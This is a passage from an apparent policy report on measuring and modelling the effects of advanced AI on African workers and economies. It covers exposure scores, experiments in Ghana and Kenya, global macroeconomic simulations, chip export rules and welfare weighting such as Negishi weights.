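A more serious problem is that multiplying by access makes more sense for gains than for losses. A farmer who cannot reach an AI tool will rarely benefit from one, but the call-centre workers in Nairobi lose their jobs if the bank in Europe has AI, whatever connection they have at home. An assessor could use the adjusted figure for benefits and the unadjusted one for displacement, but would still need an economic model for effects that arrive through trade and capital.

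Exposure also measures how much of the work AI could affect, not how much that work is worth. Deciding when to plant takes a farmer a few hours a year but can determine the harvest. Schindler and colleagues classify farming as a low-exposure sector, yet they also report that AI advice services, some delivered by text message, have raised yields and incomes by double-digit percentages, gains that an exposure score of 0.05 does not reflect.

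The scores rate AI systems that exist now, not transformative AI, and Schindler and colleagues expect the kinds of jobs affected to change quickly. If robots learned to weed and harvest cheaply, the farming score would be far too low. Even with current systems, a low average can hide serious harm to a few people. UN News (2025), reporting on the ILO's index, repeats the ILO's warning that small-scale automation could destabilise vulnerable sectors where labour protections are weak.

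### Results from the United States and Denmark

Studies of what has happened to workers since AI tools spread would be better evidence than scores, but very few concern Africans. The United Nations panel concludes that economic research on AI is biased towards advanced economies, large firms and formal work. It adds that most of the evidence comes from the United States and Europe, from uses in English, and from digital tasks that are easy to measure.

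Results differ even among rich countries. The panel reports that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a Stanford study that puts the American fall at 13%. The panel takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That is plausible, but the two results are not directly comparable, because the American figure covers one age group and the Danish result, as the panel gives it, is not limited to young workers.

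Neither result necessarily applies to Lagos or Nairobi. The American figure describes young people in salaried jobs that AI can partly do, and few young Nigerians have such jobs. Employers also have less reason to automate where wages are low. A bank that saves money by replacing a junior analyst with AI in New York might lose money by doing so in Lagos.

A finding of no effect, like the Danish one, would also mean something different in Nairobi. A Dane who loses a job can usually claim benefits. Most Kenyans cannot afford to be unemployed, so a dismissed clerk may start selling clothes or driving a motorcycle taxi within weeks. Total employment would stay the same while the clerk's income fell, so an assessor who looked only at employment would report no harm.

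AI may also prevent jobs from ever being created, which Gmyrek and colleagues call a "white-collar bypass". Clerical work gave many women and young people in today's rich countries their first good jobs, but AI could take over much of this work before African economies create it in large numbers. Because nobody would be dismissed, comparing exposed workers before and after AI arrives would not reveal the loss.

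### Usage data from AI companies

AI companies' records of use are larger and available sooner than any survey could be. Schindler and colleagues rely on Microsoft's estimates for 2025, which put use in sub-Saharan Africa at about 9%. Microsoft scales up activity on Windows devices to account for other operating systems and phones. Where most people go online by phone, the estimate depends more on this adjustment than on the activity Microsoft observed.

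Anthropic publishes figures for its Claude models by country and by task. Its Economic Index of September 2025 put use in Nigeria at about a fifth of what the country's working-age population would predict. To describe what people do with Claude, Anthropic's researchers match conversations to O\*NET tasks, so these figures also depend on the American list. *Who Counts as Exposed?* explains that they keep only tasks with at least 100 observations, about 0.0025% of traffic. This threshold protects privacy, but it may exclude work that is common in Malawi and rare among Claude's users worldwide.

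Many Africans who use AI are hard to find in either source. A trader in Lagos may ask Meta's assistant questions in WhatsApp, several people may share one phone, and a farmer may get AI advice through an agricultural officer. A start-up in Accra may run a downloaded model on its own computers, where the model's developer cannot monitor it. Usage records also leave out people who are harmed by AI without using it. This is the worst omission for a welfare assessment, and better coverage of phones would not fix it.

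### Field experiments in Africa

A randomised experiment can show how an AI tool affects people in a particular place. David Yanagizawa-Drott, an economist at the University of Zurich, describes one in Ghana in VoxDev's *What role can (should) economists play in shaping the future of AI?* (2025). A non-profit there hires graduates to teach in rural schools, and its overburdened staff had been reading applications with uneven care. The researchers randomly assigned applications to human reviewers, to an AI system, or to human reviewers who saw the AI's recommendations.

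Screening by AI alone raised the likelihood of a successful hire by about 70%. Reviewers who saw the AI's recommendations did not do significantly better than those who did not. This counts against the common assumption that AI works best as an assistant, at least for this task and this employer. The result measures only the organisation's success in hiring, so an assessor judging welfare would also want to know whether pupils learned more and what happened to the reviewers.

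*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2024) reports a five-month experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some could ask an AI mentor for advice over WhatsApp, while the others received a standard business guide. On average, the mentor made no difference to revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses were already doing well gained 15% or more, while those whose businesses were struggling did nearly 10% worse. An assessor who saw only the average would have missed the widening gap between stronger and weaker businesses.

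Results from health care are more encouraging. The United Nations panel says that studies in Kenya found improved outcomes when clinicians had AI support in English, and that health workers in Rwanda responded well to a tool that translates to and from Kinyarwanda. The Rwandan result reflects staff opinions of the tool, so it is weaker evidence that patients benefit.

Each of these experiments tested a single tool on people an organisation could recruit and follow. They are good evidence on whether a tool works, but poor evidence on how wages or prices would change if a whole economy adopted it. For example, if every trader in a market got the same good advice, some of the advantage of having it would disappear.

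### Collecting better data, and what it costs

An assessor who finds the existing data inadequate can pay for new data, but the cheapest kind can mislead. For *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, Aryee, Davies and colleagues (2025) sent an online questionnaire about AI education to people in five countries through university networks. They received 156 replies, 58% of them from Ghana and 64% from men. Only about eight replies came from Kenya and about six from Zambia. The researchers acknowledge the imbalance, which limits comparisons between countries. A similar survey about work would reach hardly any farmers or market traders.

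Household surveys avoid this by drawing a sample from the whole population and sending interviewers to people's homes. The interviewers can ask what people do all day, what they earn and whether they share a phone. If each interview cost $150, a sample of 5,000 households would cost $750,000. Results might take more than a year, long enough for the AI tools to change. Adding a dozen questions to a government's existing labour survey would cost much less, but the assessor would have to accept that survey's timetable and sample.

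Time-use data record what people do hour by hour, usually in a diary or an interview about the previous day. They suit informal work because they do not assign each person a single occupation, and they include unpaid work such as fetching water and caring for children. A researcher could score the vegetable seller's hours of bookkeeping separately from her hours in the field. But interviews are long, many people remember times poorly, and farm work changes with the seasons, so one visit is not enough. At an assumed $40 a diary, following 500 people through four seasons would cost $80,000 on top of the main survey. National time-use surveys are infrequent; South Africa's date from 2000 and 2010.

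African statistical offices could also be co-authors. They hold detailed survey records that outsiders often cannot obtain, know how local people describe their jobs, and can repeat a survey after the foreign project ends. The United Nations panel argues that the effects of AI will remain hard to measure unless countries update their statistical systems and AI developers give them more access to data. As a co-author, an office could ask for that access and help decide what to measure, instead of only supplying data after the foreign team has made those decisions.

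Co-authorship takes time and makes the study somewhat less independent. The assessor has to pay for staff who would otherwise be working on the census or the inflation figures, and agree with the statistics office on a design that serves national needs as well as the study's. A government may also press its statisticians to hold back results that embarrass it. A written agreement, made before the interviews begin, to publish the questionnaire, the anonymised data and the results would reduce that risk. Including researchers from a local university would also help, since they could publish their own analysis if the office came under pressure.

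## Modelling how advanced AI would affect African economies

Data on work show which jobs AI could affect. To estimate the resulting gains and losses, an assessor needs an economic model, a set of equations that links wages, prices, trade and investment. Some of the largest effects on Africa could begin outside the continent, for example when a European bank cancels a contract or an American pension fund moves its money. Surveys of African workplaces would not reveal these effects in advance.

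### How AI could raise or lower African incomes

Employers have reason to replace workers when AI does the job for less than their wage. Low wages therefore slow job losses in most African countries, although software can be so cheap that low wages give office staff little protection. Dismissed workers who turned to informal work would compete for customers with people already selling food or driving taxis, so workers whom AI never replaced would bear part of the loss.

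Exported services are more vulnerable because a foreign buyer decides whether to automate them. When a European bank replaces its Nairobi call centre with AI, Kenya loses foreign currency as well as wages. With fewer euros coming in, the shilling tends to weaken, which makes imported fuel and medicine more expensive for everyone. Some economists had hoped that call centres, data entry and basic coding would give poor countries a new route to growth, according to Rethink Priorities' essay *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026).

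Remittances, the money migrants send home, equal around a fifth of national income in Lesotho and The Gambia. AI could raise or lower them. If it automates office work first, newly rich households in Europe may hire more builders, cleaners and carers, many of them migrants. If robots later do that work too, or laid-off office workers compete for it, migrants will earn less and governments may admit fewer of them. None of the models described below tracks remittances.

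Commodity prices could also move in either direction. Data centres and power grids need copper and cobalt, so Zambia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) could earn more per tonne, while AI that helps factories save energy would hurt oil exporters such as Nigeria and Angola. The public does not always benefit from higher export prices. The DRC dominates the world's cobalt supply but remains one of the poorest countries, and Rethink Priorities warns that mineral income can help rulers stay in power by letting them reward supporters instead of investing.

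AI can draw capital out of a country that doesn't use it. If AI makes investment in the United States very profitable, savers move money there, and lenders elsewhere ask for higher interest. A Kenyan manufacturer then pays more for a loan, and the Kenyan government pays more on its debt. Firms buy fewer machines, which holds down wages over time.

Countries from Britain to South Korea grew rich partly by moving workers from farms into factories, and low wages helped poor countries enter export markets. If robots in Germany can sew a shirt as cheaply as workers in Ethiopia, a German company has little reason to build a factory in Ethiopia. Manufacturing provides only 7.4% of jobs in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the FII Institute (2026), so the main loss would be factory jobs that are never created. Industrialising was already becoming harder before AI, and in many developing countries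 workers leaving farms have gone into informal services instead.

Cheaper expertise would help African economies. A nurse could get help reading a scan where no radiologist works, and a small exporter could check a contract without paying a lawyer. Rethink Priorities cites its earlier finding that weather services sent by text message raised crop yields in sub-Saharan Africa by up to 66%. AI could improve tropical forecasts, which are less accurate than those for temperate regions. If most farmers harvest more, food prices fall and buyers share the benefit. Schindler and colleagues see further gains in tax collection and customs.

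AI could also help people who never use it by producing public goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which are hard to keep anyone from using. Weather forecasts are a good example. The design of a new medicine is only a partial one, since a patent can keep the medicine expensive for years. Rethink Priorities estimates that neglected tropical diseases make up about 12% of the global disease burden but attract less than 1% of research spending. AI could shorten the search for treatments, but companies will look first for drugs that rich patients buy unless somebody pays them to do otherwise. Saving a child from an infection adds almost nothing to that year's GDP, so a model that measures only output leaves out most of the benefit.

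### Automation and the price of labour

The simplest model shows how the world can become richer while a poor country becomes poorer. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, imagine a country that owns only labour. Its workers make simple goods, such as textiles, which rich countries combine with capital to produce everything else. World output is

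Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is the world's capital, L is its labour, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. The wage is (1 − α) × Y/L. Because the country sells nothing but labour, the wage also sets its terms of trade.

Automation raises α. Output grows because producers can use plentiful capital in place of scarce labour, and this raises the wage. But labour also receives a smaller share of output, which lowers the wage. A small rise in α lowers the wage overall whenever capital per worker (K/L) is below e^(1/(1−α)).

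Suppose automation raises α from 0.4 to 0.5. If K/L is 3 in the model's units, world output grows by 12% and the wage falls by 7%. If K/L is 20, output grows by 35% and the wage rises by 12%, because labour is so scarce relative to capital that the growth in output outweighs the fall in labour's share.

A country benefits from the higher return on any capital it owns. In the first case, it loses overall only if its capital per worker is below about a quarter of the world average. Many African countries are probably below that level.

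The loss might not last, because high returns on capital encourage people to build more of it, which makes labour scarcer relative to capital and raises wages again. Korinek and Stiglitz show that if capital and labour are the only inputs, and the return on capital settles back to its old level, workers end up better off. If production also needs land or minerals, whose supply is fixed, the owners of these resources can take the gains and wages can stay lower permanently.

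The effects on an African country also depend on whether it exports minerals. In the version of the model with three inputs, automation that replaces labour raises the short-run income of resource owners, because output grows and their share stays the same. The same automation could therefore hurt Lesotho, which exports clothing, and help Zambia, which exports copper. A technology that saves on resources would usually hurt a mineral exporter by cutting the price of what it sells.

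This model shows that an outright loss is possible and under what conditions, but it doesn't include specific countries, African or otherwise. An assessor who wants to know how much Lesotho, for example, would lose has to supply the data.

### Where investors put their money

*Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024), a white paper from Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, estimates the effect of capital moving to the countries that adopt AI. The simulation sorts more than 150 countries into 17 regions. Every year, firms in each region choose between their existing technology and a more automated one that uses more capital. In the main scenario, automation advances ten times faster than in recent decades, and capital's share of American income rises from about 34% to 60%.

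In Benzell and Ye's model, American output in 2050 is 71% higher than without the acceleration (another passage gives 75%), but world output hardly changes. American firms adopt the new technology at once because their workers are expensive. Firms in regions with cheap labour adopt it later, and those in China do not adopt it until 2046. People in the adopting regions expect to be rich later, so they save less now, while firms there want to invest more. Interest rates rise everywhere, and investors move their money out of the regions that have not yet adopted the technology. Benzell and Ye list Africa among the places where growth slows as a result.

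An updated version, *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026), gives figures for Africa. In its model, the world interest rate in 2050 is 7.4% with transformative AI and 2.8% without it. The table gives the results for sub-Saharan Africa without South Africa, in 2017 dollars. The amounts per head are the region's output divided by its population in the model.

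| | 2017 | 2050, baseline | 2050, transformative AI | 2100, baseline | 2100, transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, trillions | $2.6 | $10.0 | $8.0 | $29.8 | $23.0 |
| Output per head | $3,500 | $6,600 | $5,200 | $12,100 | $9,300 |
| Output per head as a share of the American level | 5.9% | 5.4% | 2.3% | 4.6% | 1.6% |

In the AI scenario, the region's output is 20% below the baseline in 2050 and 23% below it in 2100. Yet output per head in 2100 is still more than two and a half times its 2017 level. The scenario therefore shows a large loss compared with the baseline but a large gain compared with 2017. Both results are correct, so assessors should state which comparison they are making.

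The simulation's results for Africa depend heavily on an assumption about productivity. Every region's productivity grows by 1% a year from a common trend, plus a region-specific amount for catching up with richer countries. Benzell and colleagues set that amount at zero for sub-Saharan Africa, following long-run projections by other economists. In the simulation, China eventually adopts the new technology because its productivity catches up and its wages rise until automation is profitable. Sub-Saharan Africa's wages never reach that point, so the region does not adopt the technology this century. The scenario would not fit a country that leapt ahead, as many African countries did by skipping landlines for mobile phones.

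The simulation also has only one product, so it cannot represent a rise in the price of cobalt, a fall in the price of imported solar panels, or the discovery of a new medicine. It models investment and ageing in detail, but its figures for Africa leave out most of the other ways AI could affect economies there.

Its regions also match African politics poorly. South Africa is a separate region, while North Africa is grouped with the Middle East. Slides by Benzell, Lagarda and colleagues (2018) on an earlier version put Ethiopia and Mali in the Middle East as well. It is unclear from the 2026 paper whether they are still there, but it gives sub-Saharan Africa 748 million people in 2017, when the actual figure without South Africa was close to a billion. A regional result could not serve as an estimate for Kenya, and Ethiopian officials could not be sure which region's result includes their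 country.

### Productivity gains by group of countries

The IMF has modelled a much weaker AI over a single decade. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) assumes that AI raises the world's productivity by 2.4% in a high scenario and 0.8% in a low one. Each country group's productivity gain is proportional to the product of its exposure to AI, its preparedness (an IMF index of infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation) and its access to the technology.

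In services and construction that are not traded across borders, for example, exposure to AI is 0.67 in the United States and 0.47 in low-income countries, while preparedness is 0.77 and 0.35. Multiplying exposure by preparedness for each gives low-income countries a productivity gain 32% as large as that of the United States.

The gap in total output is smaller because trade and investment also respond. American output rises by 5.6% over ten years in the high scenario. A summary published by the Japanese research institute RIETI gives the gains as 5.4% in America, 2.7% in low-income countries and between 3.0% and 3.5% in emerging markets.

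Cerutti and colleagues do not report separate results for African countries. The poorest are grouped with poor countries on other continents, and Africa's emerging economies are grouped with Latin America and the Middle East. The model has no unemployment, does not track workers whom AI replaces, and assumes that nobody owns firms abroad. It represents AI only as higher productivity, so it is badly suited to finding the losses that Korinek and Stiglitz describe. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that the labour market is simplified and call their results scenarios.

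One of their findings is that AI could help African consumers. It may lower the price of services such as education and health care in rich countries, and the dollar and other rich-country currencies could then lose value against those of poorer countries. Imports would become cheaper in Nairobi, but Kenyan exporters would find it harder to compete.

Schindler and colleagues in the IMF's Africa department estimate that AI would raise the region's productivity by 0.2% over ten years if conditions stay as they are, and by up to 2.1% if AI spreads quickly. The higher gain could add about 4% to GDP, or nearly half a percentage point of growth a year. They describe the lower figure as a measure of present obstacles, not a forecast. In Global Issues' *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026), IMF authors add that sub-Saharan Africa will supply roughly half of the world's new workers by 2030, so even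 the higher gain would have to support a fast-growing workforce.

Other studies disagree about whether AI must widen the gap between countries. Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues examined 56 economies and 16 industries for the Bank for International Settlements and found that generative AI is likely to benefit advanced economies more in the near term. The World Trade Organization estimates, as reported in Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy*, that AI would raise GDP in low-income economies by 8%, but by up to 15% if they improved their digital infrastructure and used more AI. High-income economies would gain 12% in that case, so the gap would narrow.

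### Why the conclusions differ

| Source | AI assumed | How African countries enter | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Stiglitz | Automation or resource-saving technology | Not by name | A poor country can lose outright |
| Benzell and colleagues | Automation ten times faster | Mostly as one region | Output 20% below baseline in 2050 |
| Cerutti and colleagues | World productivity up 2.4% in ten years | Inside low-income and emerging-market groups | Low-income countries gain half as much as the US |
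| Schindler and colleagues | Regional productivity up 0.2% to 2.1% in ten years | Country estimates for sub-Saharan Africa | GDP up by as much as 4% |

People who expect AI to widen the income gap between countries often start from the delay in adopting technology. Suppose an African country follows the same path as the United States, ten years behind. If both grow at 2% a year, Americans are 22% richer. If both grow at 10%, Americans are 2.6 times as rich, although the delay is still ten years. Faster growth at the frontier therefore widens the income gap even if poor countries adopt AI no more slowly than they adopted earlier technologies.

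A more hopeful argument is that the same delay would protect African economies. Most Africans farm, trade or provide services in person, and AI trained mainly on American and European material is less reliable on Ethiopian law than on American law. Employers would therefore replace workers slowly, which would give governments time to learn from mistakes elsewhere. African governments also rely more on taxes on consumption and trade than on taxes on wages, so job losses would damage their budgets less. New medicines and better forecasts would reach people even if the gap between countries widened.

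Both arguments assume that poor countries adopt AI slowly. In the hopeful one, workers keep their jobs, while in the Stanford simulation, investors leave. Both can happen at once. For example, a tailor in Accra could keep her work but never get the loan for a second sewing machine. The hopeful argument is weakest for countries that depend on exported services or remittances, because employers abroad decide whether to adopt AI.

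Robots are a second point of disagreement. If AI automates office work and leaves physical work to people, rich countries will want more goods, minerals and migrant workers, and Africa's young workforce will become an advantage. If robots can cheaply sew, build and dig, poor countries will lose most of what they could sell except natural resources. The IMF models cover a single decade and do not include robots that replace most physical work, which partly explains their mild results.

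The two sides also disagree about whether the benefits spread through ideas or through machines. A clinic in Malawi can use a published treatment guideline at almost no cost, but somebody has to buy every robot with money borrowed at the higher interest rate. Poor countries therefore do better in scenarios where growth comes from copying discoveries than in those where it comes from building equipment.

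Rethink Priorities examines which obstacles have kept countries poor and concludes that AI may be best at removing those that matter least for long-run growth. One school of development economics emphasises geography, such as disease, heat and poor soils, and AI looks most useful here. Another emphasises institutions. AI could help an honest tax office catch fraud, but it could also make surveillance so cheap that a government no longer needs to keep its people content. Automation might also reduce rulers' need for a healthy, educated workforce, a need that has historically given workers some power over them. The third school emphasises trade and manufacturing, where AI threatens the usual route out of poverty.

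That conclusion rests on qualitative reasoning, with no estimate of how large each effect would be, and the essay calls for formal models of trade. The conclusion also depends on whether the aim is to assess growth or welfare. Rethink Priorities uses M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile-money service, as an example of a technology that reduced poverty, with little evidence that it raised productivity across the economy. A welfare assessment would count that reduction in poverty as a gain even if productivity did not rise, whereas a growth assessment would find little evidence of a benefit. None of the four models in the table includes surveillance or workers' political power, so an assessor who uses them would have to examine these effects separately.

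### American control over chips and models

An African firm can buy AI chips, rent an AI system over the internet, or download a model and run it on its own or rented computers. The US government has some power over each. It can require a licence for exports of advanced chips, including many that foreign factories make with American technology. It can also pressure American developers, which can change their terms or withdraw a rented system at any time. Developers cannot recall a model that a firm has already downloaded, but the firm still needs chips to run it and may not get the next version.

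Export rules can change without any African participation. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. It exempted 18 allies, none of them African. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. A data-centre developer in Nairobi who had planned around the rule would have had to redo those plans.

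Cerutti and colleagues modelled what such limits could do. In their "Limited AI Access" scenario, rich countries and China keep full access, while access falls by half in all other emerging and low-income countries. The productivity gain for the services described earlier then drops from 32% of the American gain to 16%, and the growth effect in the United States is more than three times that in low-income countries. The halving is an assumption and is not based on an estimate of any particular export rule's effects.

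A dispute in early 2026 showed that the terms on which developers offer their models are also open to political pressure. Rethink Priorities recounts that the US Department of Defense pressed Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its AI, which could include mass surveillance of Americans. Similar disputes could affect an African health ministry that builds its records system on an American model, because the developer and the US government can renegotiate the terms without consulting the ministry.

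Chinese models with downloadable weights reduce this dependence, and cheaper training methods have made these models less reliant on the best chips. Some dependence remains because large-scale use still takes computing power that most African countries lack. Schindler and colleagues expect access to cloud services and specialised chips to remain expensive, concentrated and subject to geopolitics.

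Wider access also carries risks, since a government could use a powerful model to monitor its opponents. This gives developers a reason to restrict access. Rethink Priorities raises the idea of offering frontier models to states that make credible commitments about how they will use them, but warns that such conditions could enable unfair pressure or bribery. An African government and its opposition might want very different conditions.

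### Sharing the gains

The Stanford figures give a rough idea of how much compensation might cost, though no existing body could collect the money. In the 2026 simulation, transformative AI raises American output in 2050 by $41.5 trillion and lowers sub-Saharan Africa's by $2 trillion. Making up that shortfall would take about 5% of the American gain. Compensating every other region that falls below its baseline would take most of the rest, because world output rises by only $6.4 trillion.

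AI companies could share the gains from AI by charging less. *Distributing the Windfall from Transformative Technologies* (Schnidman and Korinek) argues that a company with transformative AI would do more good by lowering its prices than by making large profits, and that it could charge least in poor countries. The paper also recommends that the company give priority to research and investment over consumption, and pay particular attention to safety, which competitive markets would neglect. However, the company would make all these decisions, and African users could not hold it to them. Customers in rich countries might also try to buy at the African price, so the company would need identity checks, which could shut out some African firms. Low prices also do little directly for households without electricity.

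Companies could instead keep their prices high and give money away. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a promise made in advance to donate part of any profits above an extreme level, such as 1% of world output. A company might sign because such profits seem unlikely, and the promise would be binding if the company made them. This competes with the first proposal, since a company that sells at cost has no windfall to donate. Unless the agreement also gave African representatives seats on the body that chose the recipients, the company or its trustees would decide who received the money.

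Taxes would move the decision to governments. Korinek and Stiglitz recommend international rules that let countries tax digital transactions within their borders, a global minimum tax on capital, and changes to competition and patent law. The African Group, African states' negotiating bloc at the United Nations, proposed the resolution that led to UN talks on a tax convention. The United States, where many of the companies are based, walked out of those talks in February 2025.

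An African government could act alone, but the kind of tax matters. Benzell and Ye found that if one country raised its corporate tax to pay every adult a basic income, AI businesses would leave and all groups would be worse off. A consumption tax did much less damage. They modelled the United States, but the reasoning also applies to Kenya because a company can move its profits and computers abroad, but not its Kenyan customers. Those customers would still pay part of a tax on AI services through higher prices.

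Direct transfers could help people who never use AI. A donor government could send cash by mobile money, fund African public services or pay for research on neglected diseases. Legislators in the donor country would decide how much to give and could end the funding in the next budget. African governments would have more control if the money came through a treaty that fixed contributions and gave recipients a vote, but the richest countries would first have to agree to give up some of their control.

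## Weighing gains to rich and poor people

Once a model has estimated the gains and losses from AI, an assessor has to add them up. As the call-centre example showed, a net gain in dollars can become a net loss when the assessor gives more weight to a poorer person's dollar.

In the example used throughout this section, an AI system raises one person's yearly consumption from $50,000 to $51,000 and cuts another's from $2,000 to $1,900.

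### Four ways of adding up

The simplest rule is to add dollars, which gives a net gain of $900. Economists usually defend this rule with a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed around 1940, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Here the richer person could hand over $100 and keep $900, though the test doesn't require them to do so.

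A second rule adds up people's utility, the economist's term for how well off a person is, and assumes that an extra dollar does less for someone who already has more. Many economists measure utility as the natural logarithm of consumption, so that equal percentage changes count roughly equally. The richer person gains 2%, or +0.020 in utility, and the poorer person loses 5%, or −0.051, for a total of −0.031. The richer person would have to gain about $2,600 to make up for the poorer person's loss of $100.

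Some philosophers and economists go further and give extra priority to the worse off. They hold that the same improvement in wellbeing matters more when it goes to someone whose life is going badly. If an assessor counts the poorer person's utility twice, the total falls to −0.083. *Priority for the worse off and the social cost of carbon* uses a rule of this kind to estimate the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide. Evidence can at least partly settle how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer, but how much priority to give the worse off is a moral question.

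Negishi weights work in the opposite direction, multiplying each person's utility by the inverse of what an extra dollar would add to it. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar adds 1/consumption, so the weight is the person's consumption. The richer person's gain becomes 50,000 × 0.0198, or about +990, and the poorer person's loss becomes 2,000 × 0.0513, or about −103. The total is again a gain, close to the dollar sum. An extra dollar adds 25 times as much to the poorer person's welfare, but the weights cancel this out by counting the richer person's welfare 25 times as heavily.

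| Rule | Richer person | Poorer person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | +1,000 | −100 | +900 |
| Logarithmic utility | +0.020 | −0.051 | −0.031 |
| Logarithmic utility, poorer person counted twice | +0.020 | −0.103 | −0.083 |
| Logarithmic utility with Negishi weights | +990 | −103 | about +890 |

The first and last rows match because adding up dollars is equivalent to using a welfare function with Negishi weights, as Bressler and Heal (2022) show in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change*. An assessor who reports only a dollar total has therefore also weighted people's welfare, perhaps without realising it.

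### Calculating a distributional weight

Distributional weights let an assessor take account of diminishing returns while still working in dollars. The formula is

weight = (reference consumption / person's consumption)^η

The reference can be any level of consumption. If it is $50,000, the richer person's weight is 1. The exponent η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At η = 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone. At η = 1, a person who consumes twice as much benefits half as much from an extra dollar, and at η = 1.5, about a third as much.

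The richer person consumes 25 times as much as the poorer one, so the poorer person's weight is 25 at η = 1 and 125 at η = 1.5. The poorer person's $100 loss then counts as $2,500 or $12,500, against the richer person's $1,000 gain. The gain and the loss balance at a weight of about 10, or an η of about 0.7. Publishing that break-even value would let readers see whether the loss outweighs the gain at the η they favor.

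These weights are accurate only for small changes in consumption. If someone loses half of what they consume, multiplying the dollars lost by the weight at η = 1 understates the loss of utility by more than a quarter. For large changes, the assessor should compare utility before and after instead.

Assessors can also go wrong by giving everyone in a country the same weight. A Kenyan investor who consumes $50,000 a year should have a weight of 1, like anyone else who consumes that much. If every Kenyan had the same high weight, a project that enriched a few people in Nairobi would be assessed as if its gains had gone to the poor.

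Adjusting exchange rates for local prices can also cause mistakes. Suppose $2,000 buys as much where the poorer person lives as $5,000 buys in the United States. The weight at η = 1 falls from 25 to 10, but the $100 loss is now worth $250, so the weighted loss is still $2,500. An assessor who adjusts consumption but not the loss will get $1,000 and wrongly conclude that the gain and the loss cancel out.

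### Negishi weights in climate economics

In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi proved that one can find the equilibrium of a competitive market by maximising a weighted sum of everyone's utility, provided each person's weight is the inverse of what an extra dollar is worth to them. This gave economists a convenient way to compute an equilibrium by guessing the weights, checking who is spending more than they own, adjusting the weights and repeating.

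*A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies* (Nordhaus and Yang, 1996) applied Negishi weights to global warming. Its model, RICE, compared what would happen if countries did nothing, cooperated or each pursued its own interest, and it took the existing distribution of income as given. Africa was not one of its ten regions. Apart from a few large economies, the model grouped countries by size, with 38 medium-sized countries in one region and 137 small ones in another. Reliable studies of climate damage in developing countries were scarce, so Nordhaus and Yang assumed that each industry would suffer as it would in the United States. Other well-known climate models, including MERGE, REMIND and WITCH, also adopted Negishi weights.

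A model that maximises the sum of utility across regions will move money from rich regions to poor ones until incomes are equal, because an extra dollar does more good in poor regions. Modellers used Negishi weights to avoid this result. The weights remove any benefit from moving money, so the model leaves incomes as they are. One group of modellers wrote in 2003 that without the weights, climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". RICE recalculated the weights for every period, which also produced a single carbon price for the whole world.

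Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, objected that Negishi weights make human welfare count for more in richer regions. She also found it inconsistent that the same models assume a dollar matters less to future generations because they will be richer, which weakens the case for cutting emissions now, but drop that assumption when comparing rich and poor people alive today. Finally, she argued that the weights were hidden in effect, if not by intention. Modellers described them in phrases such as "equalizing the shadow price of capital", and she thought it very likely that most policymakers who used the results did not know about the weights.

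Anthoff, Dennig and Emmerling later showed, in *On Differentiated Carbon Prices and Discount Rates*, that weights which change over time also lead to inefficient policies and wrongly discount the future more heavily in fast-growing countries.

Nordhaus replied that the maximisation is a way to simulate markets. If the distribution of income is unjust, he wrote, the procedure is "purely algorithmic" and has no moral force. That is a fair defence of a forecast, but not of presenting the resulting carbon price as the best policy for the world. A second defence is that economists can find the efficient policy first and leave fairness to transfers between countries. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, answers that the efficient amount of emissions cuts depends on who has the money, because richer people will pay more to avoid warming.

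Much of the dispute is about where a model should represent political limits. Rich countries are not going to equalise world incomes, and an assessor can account for this by ruling out large transfers. But this limit is not a reason to give a poor person's welfare less weight when choosing among the remaining policies. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on Stanton's article, makes this point, and Lang's study applies it.

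Lang ran the 2010 version of RICE, which has Africa as one of 12 regions, with Negishi weights and then with equal weight on everyone's utility, allowing no transfers in either case. With equal weights, the best worldwide carbon price for 2025 rose from $25 to $29 a ton. When prices could differ between regions, the best price was $338 in the United States and $5 in Africa, and total emissions were 21% lower than with Negishi weights.

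Africa accounted for nearly all of the difference in the worldwide price. When Lang gave Africans no weight and everyone else equal weight, the price path was almost the same as with Negishi weights. In RICE, Africa suffers the most from warming and has the fastest population growth, so it would prefer a price more than twice the one the United States would prefer. The effect of the weights depends on such facts. If poor regions had suffered little from warming but borne a large share of the cost of cutting emissions, equal weights could have lowered the price.

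### What this means for models of AI

Whether any model of transformative AI uses Negishi weights remains an open question, and the climate precedent is not evidence that one does. The main results of the AI models described earlier are changes in output, wages and productivity, not a weighted sum of regional welfare. According to Stanton, climate modellers needed the weights only when a model had several regions and maximised their combined welfare. An assessor of such an AI model should ask its builders how they weighted the regions.

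Dollar totals are a more immediate concern because they have the same effect and appear in almost every study. In the 2026 Stanford simulation, the United States gains about 20 times as many dollars in 2050 as sub-Saharan Africa loses.

Logarithmic utility reverses that comparison. The simulation's figures imply that, compared with a future without transformative AI, output per head rises by about 85% in the United States and falls by about a fifth in sub-Saharan Africa. If output stands in for consumption, utility rises by 0.62 for each of about 400 million Americans and falls by 0.22 for each of about 1.5 billion sub-Saharan Africans. The total loss in sub-Saharan Africa, roughly 330 million, is therefore larger than the total gain in the United States, roughly 250 million. This rough calculation ignores other regions and assumes that everyone within a region has the region's average consumption.

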